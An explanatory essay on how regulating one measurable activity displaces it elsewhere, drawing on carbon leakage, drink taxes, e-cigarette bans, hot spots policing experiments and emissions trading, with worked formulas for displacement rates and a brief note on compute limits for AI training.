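# Displacement effects of regulating one observable activity: carbon leakage, drug enforcement, finance and limits on AI training runs

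## What displacement is, how it is counted and what makes it large

Displacement happens when restricting one activity increases another that the rule does not cover. For example, when a city taxes sugary drinks, some residents buy them outside the city, and when a state bans flavoured e-cigarettes, some users take up smoking. Several fields came upon the idea separately and named it differently. Climate economists call it carbon leakage, drug trade researchers call it the balloon effect, and bank supervisors call it regulatory arbitrage.

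The more activity a rule displaces, the less of its apparent success is real. If a restriction removes 100 units of something and 90 reappear elsewhere, official figures for the regulated place or product will show a large reduction, but the total will have fallen by only 10. If 10 reappear, the total will have fallen by 90, and the objection that people will just do it somewhere else is correct but matters little. Both outcomes occur, and which is more likely depends a good deal on how much of the activity the rule covers, how easily others can expand, and how much buyers will pay before they give it up.

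### The measured activity and the harm

A regulator has to write a rule about something an inspector can count, which is rarely what the regulator cares about. Under a climate law, regulators count the tonnes of carbon dioxide emitted inside a border, but the harm comes from the gas in the whole atmosphere. Officials running an eradication programme count hectares of coca, the shrub used to make cocaine, but the harm is addiction and violence, much of it in other countries.

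Limits on artificial intelligence (AI) have the same structure. Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP), or arithmetic steps, that a developer uses to train a model. Inference compute is the number of operations the finished model uses each time it answers or acts. A limit on training runs would count training FLOP, but the harm depends on what a model can do, and that also depends on inference compute and the quality of the training methods.

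Harm can change without a matching change in activity, even when nobody evades the rules. The review *Effectiveness and Policy Determinants of Sugar-Sweetened Beverage Taxes* reports that one year after the United Kingdom introduced its soft drinks levy in 2018, people were buying the same volume of soft drinks as before, but the drinks contained 10% less sugar than earlier trends would have predicted. The levy would have looked like a failure if judged by volume alone. *A globally relevant data-driven assessment of carbon leakage from forestry* similarly concludes that timber harvested elsewhere, the usual measure of leakage, is a poor proxy for carbon released elsewhere.

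### Five channels

People can get round a rule by going to another place, another firm, another product or another time, or by hiding what they do.

The most familiar kind of displacement is a move to another place. In January 2017 Philadelphia began to tax sweetened drinks at 1.5 cents an ounce. *Association of a Beverage Tax on Sugar-Sweetened and Artificially Sweetened Beverages* (2019) reports that chain-store sales of taxed drinks in the city then fell by about 1.3 billion ounces, or 51%, while sales in the Pennsylvania zip codes along the boundary rose by 308 million ounces, offsetting 24% of the fall. However, *Evaluation of Changes in Prices and Purchases*, which covers five American drinks taxes, found no significant change in sales in neighboring areas (an estimated fall of 2.4%, with a 95% confidence interval from −12.8% to 8.1%). The results may differ partly because the five-tax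 analysis used three-digit zip codes, which cover such large areas that extra sales at a few shops near the boundary would hardly change an area's total.

A customer can also switch to another firm without leaving the area. Utah's ban on flavoured e-cigarettes exempts adult-only tobacco shops, so a buyer who can no longer get them at a petrol station can go to a tobacconist (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025, *State E-Cigarette Flavor Restrictions and Tobacco Product Use in Youths and Adults*). When a rule raises costs for only some firms in an industry, prices shift customers to competitors outside the rule, which keep their old costs and gain market share.

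People switch products quickly when a close substitute is already on sale. In early 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration restricted flavoured cartridge-based e-cigarettes. Cheng and colleagues recount that adolescents soon moved to disposable ones, which the restriction exempted.

Displacement to another time usually means waiting. Offenders can wait out a police crackdown because everyone knows it will end. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Step 48*, a guide for police analysts, gives the example of a measure that applies only at weekends. Saturdays and Sundays have 25 fewer crimes, but Mondays and Fridays have 10 more. An analyst who used Mondays and Fridays as the baseline would overstate the measure's effect, so midweek days are a safer comparison.

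The last channel is concealment, in which the activity continues but is no longer recorded. The review *Toxicity and Appeal of Flavoured E-Cigarettes and Flavour Ban Outcomes* describes a study in which flavour bans were associated with a large fall in the share of young adults who took up vaping, but no significant fall among 12- to 17-year-olds. According to the review, this is probably because adolescents were already buying illegally. Concealment distorts the evidence more than the other channels do, because a hidden sale exaggerates the fall in the regulated activity without producing a recorded rise anywhere else. A simple count therefore shows a large success and no displacement.

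Criminologists define displacement a little differently. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* lists changes of place, time, target, tactic and offence, and uses the term only when offenders change their own behaviour. If police arrest a dealer and a newcomer takes over the corner, that is "replacement". This distinction matters much less when regulating a market, because the harm returns whoever the supplier is, and it is simpler to treat the newcomer as another firm.

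### The displacement rate

The displacement rate is the increase elsewhere divided by the fall in the regulated activity. Ritz (2009) defines the leakage rate for emissions this way in *Carbon leakage under incomplete environmental regulation*. Both the increase and the fall are differences from what would have happened without the rule, which nobody observes.

The harm-weighted rate multiplies this by the harm that one uncovered unit does, relative to one covered unit:

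harm-weighted rate = displacement rate × (harm per uncovered unit ÷ harm per covered unit)

Suppose a rule cuts an activity by 100 units, and a substitute that is twice as harmful per unit grows by 30. The rule has displaced 30% of the activity but 60% of the harm, because 30 units of the substitute do as much damage as 60 of the original. The net reduction in harm is equivalent to cutting 40 units of the original activity, rather than the 70 you would get by counting units alone.

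How displaced activity is weighted can matter more than how much of it there is. In *Estimating Leakage from Forest Carbon Sequestration Programs*, Murray, McCarl and Lee (2004) simulated closing forest to logging in two parts of the United States. About 16% of the carbon benefit leaked when the reserve was old-growth forest in the Pacific Northwest, and 68% when it was in the South-central states. They attribute part of the difference to old growth holding much more carbon than the younger southern forest where the displaced logging takes place. Protecting the southern forest instead pushes logging towards forest that holds more carbon.

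A further correction applies when regulated firms become cleaner as well as smaller. Suppose regulated firms make 100 units with one unit of harm each, then cut output by 10 units and harm per unit by 10%. Their total harm falls from 100 to 81. If unregulated rivals expand by 6 units at the old harm per unit, they replace 60% of the output that was cut but only 6/19, or 32%, of the harm. Ritz separates algebraically how dirty unregulated firms are compared with regulated ones, how much output moves, and how much regulated firms clean up. A forecaster who has an estimate only for the output that moves still needs the other two.

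A displacement rate also depends on where the boundary is drawn, and sometimes this alone explains wide differences between estimates. In the 1990s the US government sharply restricted logging in the national forests of the Pacific Northwest, which took about 2.1 billion board feet a year off the market. Murray and colleagues report estimates, from an earlier econometric model, of how much of that timber was replaced by logging elsewhere. The share nearly doubles as the boundary widens, from 43% when only private land in the same region is counted to 58% with the rest of the United States and 84% with Canada as well.

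### Rates above 100% and below zero

A harm-weighted rate above 100% means that the rule has increased total harm. This can happen even if the activity does not grow overall, as long as the substitute is harmful enough.

Bans on flavoured e-cigarettes may be a real case of displacement causing net harm. Friedman, Pesko and Whitacre (2024), in *Flavored E-Cigarette Sales Restrictions and Young Adult Tobacco Use*, compared Americans aged 18 to 29 in states with and without bans, before and after the bans took effect. Relative to the other states, daily vaping fell by 3.6 percentage points and daily smoking rose by 2.2, a displacement rate of 61%. They also cite a survey of experts who estimated, on average, that vaping does 37% as much damage to healthy life expectancy as smoking. By that estimate, a ban does net harm if it produces more than 37 new daily smokers for every 100 fewer daily vapers.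 The study found 61, which gives a harm-weighted displacement rate of about 165%.

That number is uncertain, because the confidence intervals (a fall of 2.1 to 5.0 percentage points in vaping, a rise of 1.0 to 3.4 in smoking) allow for a displacement rate below the break-even point. Cheng and colleagues, using current rather than daily use among 18- to 24-year-olds, estimated that in 2022 vaping fell by 6.7 points and smoking rose by 2.7. The rise in smoking was 40% of the fall in vaping, and its harm was about 109% of the harm avoided, so the net effect on harm was close to zero. Their results varied by state and year, and they found no rise in smoking among people over 25. Both teams relied on the same telephone survey of adults, so the second study is only a partial check on the first. The evidence that smoking rose as vaping fell among young adults seems fairly solid, but it is much less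 certain that total harm rose.

A rate below zero means the harm also fell where the rule did not apply. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits* (1994), named this effect diffusion of benefits and described two causes. One is deterrence, which spreads when people overestimate how far the risk of being caught extends. A bus company in the north of England put live cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummies on three more, and vandalism fell sharply across the whole fleet. The company had taken one of the camera buses round the local schools, and the children could not tell which other buses had cameras. Similarly, thefts and vandalism in a university's car parks fell from 138 to 65 in the year after cameras went up, and the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing notes that they fell just as much in the one car park the cameras did not cover.

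The other mechanism is discouragement, in which people give up the activity because the reward no longer justifies the effort. On a British housing estate, burglars had been emptying coin-fed gas and electricity meters. The authorities replaced the meters only in homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk of burglary fell across the estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding cash in any given home.

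These are small cases, and Clarke and Weisburd acknowledge that researchers had come across diffusion by accident and had never set out to measure it. The cases show that diffusion happens, but give little indication of how often. A study designed to look for it may not find it. Neff Warner, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Investigation of spillover effects of a sugar-sweetened beverage tax on beverage purchasing*, tested whether publicity about Seattle's drinks tax had also put off shoppers in nearby communities that share the city's media but not its tax. Sales of a typical taxed drink fell by 20% in Seattle but rose by about 1% in the nearby communities, a change well within the noise. Diffusion by deterrence also depends on uncertainty about where a rule stops, so it is probably less common when the rule is a published number and the people subject to it have lawyers.

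Prices can produce negative rates too. One of the forest simulations by Murray and colleagues gave a rate of −4.4%. They suggest that higher timber prices may have led owners elsewhere to manage their forests better, but they advise against reading much into a single small figure.

### A forecast from supply and demand

Before a rule exists, forecasters have no rise and fall to compare. For goods sold in a common market, they can use a short formula from economics that takes three quantities. The elasticity of supply, ε, is the percentage by which sellers raise output when the price rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, η, is the percentage change in the quantity buyers want after the same price rise; it is negative, so |η| stands for its size. The share of total output that comes from sellers outside the rule is s, and coverage is the remainder, 1 − s.

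For example, suppose covered sellers make 400 of the 1,000 units sold in a market each year and uncovered sellers make 600, so s = 0.6. A rule then requires the covered sellers to make 100 fewer. At the old price, buyers still want 1,000 units but only 900 are on sale, so the price rises. As it rises, uncovered sellers make more and buyers buy less. The price stops rising when the extra output and the reduced buying add up to 100 units.

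Write c for the cut as a percentage of the whole market (here 10%) and p for the percentage rise in price. Uncovered sellers expand by εp per cent of their own output, which is sεp per cent of the market. Buyers cut back by |η|p per cent. The market clears when

c = sεp + |η|p, so that p = c / (sε + |η|)

The displacement rate is the uncovered expansion divided by the cut:

displacement rate = sεp / c = sε / (sε + |η|)

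The displacement rate does not depend on the size of the cut. With ε = 1 and |η| = 0.4, the price rises by 10%, uncovered sellers add 60 units, buyers purchase 40 fewer, and the rate is 60%. The table repeats this calculation, always with a cut of 100 units and ε = 1.

| Uncovered share (s) | Size of demand elasticity | Price rise | Added by uncovered sellers | Given up by buyers | Displacement rate |
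|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 10% | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 14% | 86 | 14 | 86% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 20% | 20 | 80 | 20% |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 50% | 50 | 50 | 50% |

Displacement is larger when buyers hardly respond to price, because they turn to sellers the rule doesn't cover instead of buying less. It is smaller when the rule covers more of the market, because fewer sellers are left to expand. Even a rule that covers 90% of output loses half its effect if buyers hardly respond to price, as the last row shows.

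Murray and colleagues derived the formula for timber, in slightly different notation. Prest, Fell and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Emissions Reductions from Supply-side Fossil Fuel Interventions*, derived the matching result for a single barrel of oil withheld from the world market, where s is practically 1 and the rate becomes ε / (ε + |η|). They use it to argue against the common claim that other producers replace every withheld barrel. That would happen only if buyers ignored the price entirely or other producers could expand without limit at constant cost, and neither is true of oil. When supply and demand respond about equally to price, other producers replace about half of the withheld oil.

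For the Pacific Northwest logging restrictions, the formula gives displacement of 87%, against 84% from the full econometric model. Murray and colleagues took the formula's elasticities from that same model, so the match shows that three numbers can approximate the full model's result, but it doesn't test the formula against what loggers did.

Even for a small restriction, the formula needs the price elasticity of total demand, not of demand for the restricted supplier's output. In an example from Murray and colleagues, a timber exporter with 1% of the world market faces an elasticity of around −200, which would imply almost no displacement. But its customers appear that sensitive to price only because they can buy from the rest of the world, and that switching is the displacement being measured. The elasticity of total demand in the example is −1, which gives a displacement rate of about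 a half. A smaller restriction displaces less activity in total than a larger one, but a greater share of the activity it cuts.

### What the formula leaves out

The derivation assumes that uncovered sellers are already in business and can adjust their output smoothly. But moving a factory or opening a mine has a large upfront cost, so a mild rule may move nothing while a slightly stricter one may move a whole plant. A displacement rate measured under the mild rule is therefore a poor guide to the rate under the stricter one. The derivation also assumes that sellers take the price as given. Ritz shows that in an industry of a few large firms that take one another's output into account when choosing their own, rivals replace more than half of the output that covered firms cut whenever the demand curve is a straight line.

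Time affects displacement only through the choice of elasticities. Hardly any buyers or sellers can adjust within a few months, and short-run elasticities for oil are often indistinguishable from zero. Prest and colleagues argue for using long-run elasticities, which are larger for both sellers and buyers. Because both grow, displacement may rise or fall over time, so an evaluation from the first year is weak evidence about displacement in the tenth.

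Innovation changes the elasticities. Shale drilling raises displacement because it made American oil output more responsive to price, while cheaper electric cars lower it because they make drivers more willing to give up petrol. A restriction that raises the price of something also gives people a reason to invent a way round it, and elasticities estimated from past data don't account for inventions prompted by the restriction.

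Uncovered goods may also be imperfect replacements for covered ones. Murray and colleagues add a parameter for this, and if only half of the lost demand turns to uncovered sellers, the 60% in the first row of the table drops to about 33%. They warn against assuming imperfect substitution too readily. Few other woods can replace mahogany, but if a reserve in Bolivia restricts logging, buyers who insist on mahogany will get it from Brazil.

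Finally, the formula counts units rather than harm. A barrel from Canadian oil sands causes emissions of about 650 kilograms of carbon dioxide equivalent. Prest and colleagues estimate that withholding one saves 350 kilograms if the replacement comes from the world's average mix of fields, and 280 if it comes from other oil sands. Harm also depends on whether buyers who give up the regulated product switch to another one. In the first row of the table, uncovered sellers supplied 60 units and buyers gave up 40. If buyers replaced half of those 40 with a substitute twice as harmful, the substitute would cause as much harm as 40 units of the regulated product. Added to the 60 from uncovered sellers, that would cancel the rule's entire benefit, despite a forecast displacement rate of 60%.

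## Measuring displacement against a comparison group, with evidence from policing

Analysts usually estimate what would have happened without a rule by using a comparison group, a similar place where the rule does not apply. They assume that the two places would otherwise have changed by the same amount, and subtract the change in the comparison place from the change in the regulated one. Economists call this method difference-in-differences. It works when a rule affects only the place where it applies. Displacement makes the method unreliable, because the activity often moves to the place most like the regulated one.

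### Contaminated comparison groups

Suppose a regulated region falls from 100 units to 90 while its comparison region rises from 100 to 104, and the whole of that rise is activity that left the regulated region. The standard estimate is

(90 − 100) − (104 − 100) = −14

But the two regions together went from 200 units to 194, so the true net change is −6 and the displacement rate is 4/10, or 40%. The method makes the benefit look more than twice as large as it is because it counts the displaced units twice, once in the regulated region's fall and again as a rising trend that the rule appears to have held back.

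More generally, if the regulated activity falls by F and the displacement rate is r, the standard estimate of the reduction is F(1 + r), but the true net reduction is F(1 − r). At a displacement rate of 80%, the estimate is nine times the true reduction. At 100%, there is no net reduction, but the estimate is twice the fall in the regulated region. More displacement therefore makes the rule look more effective. Diffusion of benefits makes the method underestimate the reduction. If the rule had reduced activity in the comparison region to 96, the method would estimate a change of −6 when the true change was −14.

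Assigning the rule at random doesn't solve this problem. *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) shows that when effects spill over, a simple comparison of treated and untreated units can overstate or understate the effect. Butts (2021), in *Difference-in-Differences with Spatial Spillovers*, separates the bias caused by spillovers onto the comparison group from the bias caused by spillovers between treated places. For example, if police crack down on two adjoining neighbourhoods, some dealers from each may move into the other, and both crackdowns will look weaker than they would have been alone.

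A larger comparison group mostly hides the problem. If the 4 displaced units had spread over ten comparison regions of 100 units each, the average region would have risen by only 0.4, and the standard estimate would be −10.4. That is close to the true fall of 10 in the regulated region, but the net change across all regions is still −6, and an average rise of 0.4 is easy to mistake for noise.

### Target, buffer and distant control

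An analyst who compares only two regions cannot tell displacement from a general upward trend, so criminologists use three areas. The target is where the police act. The buffer is a ring around it, where displaced crime would most likely go. The distant control is a similar area too far away to receive displaced crime, so crime there shows the general trend. In every row of the table below, crime falls from 100 to 90 in the target and rises from 100 to 104 in the buffer, but the conclusion depends on how crime changes in the distant control.

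| Distant control | Fall in target against trend | Rise in buffer against trend | Displacement rate | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 → 100 | 10 | 4 | 40% | −6 |
| 100 → 102 | 12 | 2 | 17% | −10 |
| 100 → 104 | 14 | 0 | 0% | −14 |

The buffer area has to be wide enough to catch displaced crime, but not so wide that the displaced crime is hard to detect among the rest. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises analysts to look wherever they have a specific reason to expect displacement. This is usually nearby, but a street prostitution market may shift to an existing market across town. The distant control area has to be beyond the reach of displacement but still share the target area's trends. For goods traded worldwide, there may be no such place.

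Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects of Crime Prevention Activity*, turned the three-area design into a single number, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). Write T, B and C for the crime counts in the target, buffer and control, with 1 for before the intervention and 2 for after:

WDQ = (B₂/C₂ − B₁/C₁) ÷ (T₂/C₂ − T₁/C₁)

Suppose crime falls from 200 to 120 in the target, from 300 to 285 in the buffer and from 1,000 to 900 in the control. The numerator is 0.317 − 0.300 = 0.017, the denominator is 0.133 − 0.200 = −0.067, and the quotient is −0.25.

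Counting crimes gives the same answer. Crime in the control area fell by 10%, so without the intervention the target would have had 180 crimes and the buffer 270. The target ended 60 below its expected count and the buffer 15 above, so 15/60, or 25%, of the reduction was displaced. When crime in the target falls relative to the control, the quotient is therefore the displacement rate with its sign reversed. A value of −1 means that displacement cancelled the whole gain, and a positive value means diffusion. The raw count in the buffer fell in this example, so anyone who ignored the control would have reported diffusion.

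An analyst should first check that the target did better than the control. If it did not, the quotient's denominator is close to zero or has the wrong sign, and the quotient cannot be interpreted.

The quotient also has no usable margin of error. Wheeler (2018), in *A simple weighted displacement difference test to evaluate place based crime interventions*, concluded that confidence intervals could not be put around it and proposed a statistic that allows them, which uses a difference instead of a ratio.

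Counts this small have large margins of error. If the units in the first worked case were independent crimes, chance alone would typically shift each count by roughly its square root. The net change of −6 would then have a standard error of about 20 and a 95% confidence interval from −45 to +33, which is too wide to detect a real displacement rate of 40%.

### Hot spots and the streets around them

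The criminologist Thomas Reppetto argued in 1976 that if police protect some places, offenders will move to unprotected ones. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) still cites this as the main criticism of hot spots policing, which concentrates officers on the few streets or addresses with the most crime.

For decades, researchers measured displacement only as a secondary outcome. Weisburd and colleagues (2010), in *The Police Foundation Displacement and Diffusion Study*, describe their work in Jersey City as the first they know of to make it the primary outcome. Police targeted one site for street prostitution and one for drug dealing over six months, mainly with conventional enforcement. Researchers counted incidents at each site and within one and two blocks of it over nine months, and adjusted for citywide trends. Prostitution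 fell by 45% and drug activity by 58% at the targeted sites, and both also fell in the surrounding blocks. Fieldwork and interviews with arrested offenders supported the conclusion that offenders had not simply moved to nearby blocks.

Direct observation is a strength because it doesn't depend on anyone reporting a crime. But the study covered only two sites, and both were markets where customers need to know where to find sellers, which plausibly ties sellers to a place. The researchers planned a third site, for burglary, but dropped it because the police did too little there. Burglars have no customers to keep, so they might have moved more readily.

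In 2009, Guerette and Bowers reviewed 102 evaluations of place-based measures. About a quarter showed signs of displacement and about a quarter showed signs of diffusion, according to the summary in *Place-based interventions at scale* (Blattman, Green and colleagues, 2019). Braga and colleagues later gathered 65 studies of hot spots policing, containing 78 separate tests. Researchers reported noteworthy falls in crime in 62 of these tests, but the average effect was small, and smaller still in the randomized studies. They had looked for displacement or diffusion in only 46 of the tests, and in those the surrounding areas improved on average.

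Results vary considerably around the average. In Philadelphia, researchers randomly assigned foot patrols to 60 of 120 violent hot spots for twelve weeks. Violent street crime fell by 23%, and some of it moved nearby, though less than the patrols had prevented. An average across all offences can also easily conceal displacement of one of them. In Newark, extra patrols reduced violence in the surrounding block as well, but robbery there rose. In Camden, an evaluation using the weighted displacement quotient found diffusion for violence, burglary and drug crime, but displacement for vehicle crime.

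Later overviews reach similar conclusions. *Crime place policy and politics* (2024) covers 17 systematic reviews and concludes that place-based strategies do not substantially displace crime to nearby areas. *The unintended consequences of crime prevention measures*, from CREST Research, a British centre that studies security threats, covers studies published up to March 2021. It reports that 38 of the 69 studies that tried to measure displacement found it, compared with 30 of the 33 that tried to measure diffusion, and infers that diffusion is more likely.

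That inference is weak because a count in a buffer zone can go up or down, so a study able to detect diffusion there could also have detected displacement. Both shares should therefore be calculated from the same set of studies. If the 33 studies are all among the 69, diffusion appeared in 43% of the 69 and displacement in 55%, though neither figure measures how much crime moved.

Most of this evidence also concerns distances of a few blocks. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits in large-scale geographic areas* searched for both experiments and quasi-experiments (comparisons without random assignment) in areas larger than hot spots, but all 43 eligible studies were quasi-experiments. Policing research therefore gives much better evidence about crime moving to nearby streets than about crime moving to another city.

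### The Bogotá experiment

Blattman and colleagues doubted that the earlier studies supported such a firm consensus. The median study of hot spots policing had fewer than 30 hot spots in each treatment group. Yet in one meta-analysis, eight of 13 estimates of effects on nearby areas had p-values below 0.001, so chance alone would almost never produce results that large. Blattman and colleagues' own experiment had hundreds of treated streets and did not reach that precision. They suspected that many earlier analyses understated their margins of error.

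In 2016 researchers worked with the city of Bogotá to randomly assign 1,919 street segments, each running between two intersections, to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services such as lighting and rubbish collection, both, or neither. The 756 segments with extra patrols received about 77 more minutes of police time a day, in addition to the usual 92. The city added no officers, so the extra time came from other segments. Because an average patrol area has 130 segments, adding time on two of them reduced patrols on each of the others by only about a minute a day.

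The researchers sorted untreated streets into three bands by distance from the nearest treated street: under 250 metres, 250 to 500 metres, and over 500 metres. Crime did not differ significantly between the two outer bands, so they used both as the control and the inner band as the buffer. They also used police records for tens of thousands of streets outside the experiment to estimate the effect on nearby streets.

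Streets near the busy centre have more crime than most, and they lie close to so many experimental streets that nearly every random draw would put them in the buffer. A simple comparison then mistakes their ordinary crime for displacement. Blattman and colleagues corrected for this by weighting each street by the inverse of its chance of landing in its group. They also simulated the random assignment thousands of times to see how large an effect chance alone could produce. Without these corrections, the estimated displacement was much larger and highly significant, which shows that faulty methods can make displacement appear where there is none as well as hide it.

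With the corrections, the two programmes prevented about 101 reported crimes on treated streets, while nearby streets had about 914 more. The table gives the estimated net change for the city over the eight months.

| Reported crimes | Net change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | +813 | −914 to +1,926 |
| Property | +990 | −316 to +1,941 |
| Violent | −177 | −894 to +347 |
| Homicide and sexual assault (within violent) | −60 | −176 to +56 |

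Taken literally, the totals imply a displacement rate of about 900%, or nine new crimes for each one prevented. A small error magnified by multiplication is a much more likely explanation than offenders changing streets. The estimated effect of patrols on a nearby street was 0.017 crimes, not significantly different from zero, and this was multiplied by 52,095 streets. When Blattman and colleagues instead used the number of treated streets nearby, the estimate for total crime was slightly negative.

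In the version published in 2021, they say they can rule out a fall in total crime of more than 2%. This is weaker evidence against hot spots policing than it sounds, because the 101 crimes prevented on treated streets were only about a quarter of one per cent of the city's total, and a 2% fall would have required very large diffusion. The experiment is decent evidence against diffusion on that scale but weak evidence for displacement. It doesn't quite exclude the average diffusion effect from an earlier meta-analysis, which is at the very edge of the experiment's 90% confidence interval.

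Even an experiment this large could not have detected ordinary displacement. Extra patrols prevented about 74 crimes on the streets that received them. If 40% of those crimes had moved nearby, that would have added about 30 across 52,095 streets, or 0.0006 per street. The estimate that was not statistically significant was about thirty times as large.

The contrast between property and violent crime is the most useful result for a forecaster, although the evidence for it is only moderate (p = 0.071 for the difference). Blattman and colleagues suggest that a thief who wants money still wants it after seeing a police officer and goes elsewhere, while a fight that an officer prevents may not happen at another time or place. This fits other work they cite, in which drunk drivers in India took other routes when police set up checkpoints. A business that loses a profitable activity to a new rule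 also has a lasting motive, so property crime is probably the better guide to what it will do.

### Checks to make on any estimate

- Which channels did the analyst observe? Of the 38 studies in the CREST Research review that found displacement, 28 found a change of place. Only one found a change of target, after a scheme for marking household property: burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose. A study that counted only homes in the next street would have missed it. At the port of Rotterdam, tighter security was followed by port employees becoming involved in cocaine trafficking. CREST Research warns that far less is known about these other channels than about movement between places, so the small number of findings does not show that they are rare.

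- Could concealment explain the fall? In the Bogotá survey, only about 27% of victims of crimes other than homicide said they had reported them. If extra patrols had changed people's willingness to report, the police figures would have moved without any change in crime. The researchers asked residents about this and found no difference on treated streets. Many evaluations have no such check.

- What period does the estimate cover? In Minneapolis, a programme at residential addresses with many emergency calls cut those calls by 15% in its first six months, but by only 6% over the full year. Blattman and colleagues note that some studies measure nearby crime only after the extra policing has ended, when displaced offenders may already have returned.

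- How much displacement could the study have detected? Take the fall in the regulated activity, multiply it by the smallest displacement rate that would matter, and divide by the number of places the activity could have gone. If the result is well below the study's margin of error per place, the study had too little statistical power to find it.

- Does a null result exclude a rate that would change the decision? Suppose a rule cuts 100 units in the target, and the estimated change in the buffer is zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −50 to +50. The analyst can truthfully report no significant displacement, but a rate of 50% fits the data as well as a rate of −50% does. If the rule is worth its cost only when at least 70 of the 100 units stay gone, the study has not settled the question. The same check applies to carbon leakage, where models often forecast displacement that studies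 of recorded data fail to find.

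## Relocation across borders: carbon leakage

Governments that price carbon often use emissions trading. They cap covered firms' total emissions and issue permits up to the cap, each allowing one tonne of carbon dioxide. Firms that can cut emissions cheaply sell spare permits to firms that can't, so the permit price becomes the cost of emitting a tonne. Chen, Di Gregorio and Paavola (2026), in *Carbon leakage in emissions trading systems*, report that 38 such systems operated in 2025 and covered about 23% of the world's greenhouse gas emissions. Many producers outside these systems pay nothing to emit, and leakage arises from that difference in cost.

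By carbon leakage, economists usually mean leakage caused by lost competitiveness. A carbon price raises the costs of covered producers, so some customers buy from uncovered ones instead. Over time, firms may also build new plants where the carbon price doesn't apply, which economists call investment leakage.

Fuel prices can cause leakage without any firm moving or losing a customer. When covered firms burn less coal, oil and gas, world prices fall and users outside the regulation burn more. The reverse happens when a producer withholds oil, which raises the price and leads other sellers to supply more.

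Technology works in the opposite direction. If a cap leads firms to develop cleaner methods and firms outside the system copy them, emissions fall there too. A carbon price also changes people's incomes and what they buy, and models differ on whether this raises or lowers emissions elsewhere.

Finally, emissions can leak inside a country when a system covers only part of a sector. Most systems exempt small plants to save on administration, and two of the modelling studies that Chen and colleagues review find that these exemptions push production towards smaller and dirtier firms. A third finds that higher electricity prices lead households and businesses to burn fuel themselves, which the cap on power stations does not cover.

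### Forecasts from models

Chen and colleagues collected 25 modelling studies that forecast a leakage rate. The rates range from −8.25% to 90%, with a mean of about 27%. Chen and colleagues call the mean illustrative because it averages over different policies, countries and industries. They then ran a regression on 217 estimates from these studies to see which assumptions are associated with higher or lower rates.

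The forecast leakage rate is about 4.7 percentage points lower for every ten additional percentage points of global emissions that a policy covers, but the effect is larger when coverage is already high. With the elasticities from the first rows of the earlier supply-and-demand table, raising coverage from 10% to 20% lowers displacement by less than 3 points, while raising it from 80% to 90% lowers it by 13.

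Leakage also depends on which countries join. In a model by Paroussos and colleagues, leakage through competitiveness drops from 28% to 3% if China joins the European Union's effort, because China has a large market and makes a lot of energy-intensive goods. Boeters and Bollen find that including fuel exporters reduces leakage through fuel prices. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the countries left out are the ones that could expand, as well as the percentage of emissions covered.

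Measures to prevent leakage lower its forecast rate by about 9 percentage points. Most of the evidence concerns border charges on imports, which lower the rate by about 8 points. Subsidies tied to output lower it by about 6.5 points, but that figure is not statistically significant because too few estimates include them.

Higher carbon prices are associated with lower leakage rates, with a coefficient of −0.21 percentage points per dollar. This is odd, since one would expect a higher price to drive out a larger share of activity. Chen and colleagues describe the coefficient as close to zero, which is a little misleading because a price $50 higher would go with a leakage rate about 10 percentage points lower.

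The price probably does not cause this. In models of the whole economy, the price is an output, and a larger coalition or a border charge changes both the price and the leakage. In the other models, where the modeller sets the price, the coefficient is no longer significant.

The type of model makes a large difference too. About two thirds of the studies use computable general equilibrium models, which simulate all the markets in an economy at once, and these forecast rates about 17 percentage points lower than the rest. The others often look at a single fuel or carbon-intensive industry, where leakage is probably highest. But an earlier review, *Would border carbon adjustments prevent carbon leakage and heavy industry competitiveness losses?* (Branger and Quirion, 2014), found higher rates in general equilibrium models. Chen and colleagues suggest that the few models of other types in that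 review happened to give unusually low rates. The earlier review also found a much lower average of 14% without border charges, with a typical range of 5% to 25%. Neither review's average is a good forecast for a particular policy.

Leakage estimates from a single model can also vary widely with its assumptions. *Revisiting Carbon Leakage* (Misch and Wingender, 2021) cites a model by Babiker in which leakage ranges from 25% to 130%, depending on how firms compete and how readily buyers swap one country's goods for another's.

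### Pooled results from recorded data

Ex-post studies usually estimate how an emissions trading system changed one outcome, such as imports or the number of foreign subsidiaries, and rarely estimate a leakage rate. Chen and colleagues dropped the studies with a medium or high risk of bias, sorted the rest by outcome and pooled the estimates.

| Outcome | Studies pooled | Pooled effect | 95% confidence interval |
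|---|---|---|---|
| International trade in goods | 3 | 0.03 | −0.03 to 0.09 |
| Power generation outside regulated US regions | 4 | 0.22 | −0.03 to 0.46 |
| Coal power only | – | 0.05 | 0.00 to 0.09 |
| Other power, mainly gas | – | 0.39 | −0.05 to 0.83 |
| Emissions moved between plants of one firm | 4 | 0.04 | −0.02 to 0.10 |
| Investment | 4 | 1.07 | 0.54 to 1.59 |

None of these effects is a leakage rate, which is the rise in emissions elsewhere divided by the cut at home. The investment figure does not mean that 107% of the emissions cut reappeared elsewhere. To calculate leakage from it, you need to know how much the new plants emit and how much emissions fell at home. Suppose covered firms double their foreign plants from 10 to 20, and each plant emits one unit. If the firms' emissions at home fell by 100 units, the leakage rate is 10%. If they fell by only 12, it is 83%, even though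 the effect on investment is the same.

With that caution, the table shows no significant effect on trade in goods or on transfers within firms, a small rise in coal power outside the regulated American regions, and a clear effect on investment. Each result rests on three or four studies that measure outcomes in different ways. As an exception to the trade result, Wang and Kuusi found a small amount of leakage from the European system when they measured the carbon in imports using recent data.

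### European industry

The European Union's Emissions Trading System began in 2005 and grew to cover some 14,000 power stations and industrial plants in 31 countries. These sites produced roughly 40% of the EU's greenhouse gas emissions. Plants below a certain capacity are exempt, so researchers can compare covered firms with uncovered ones in the same industry.

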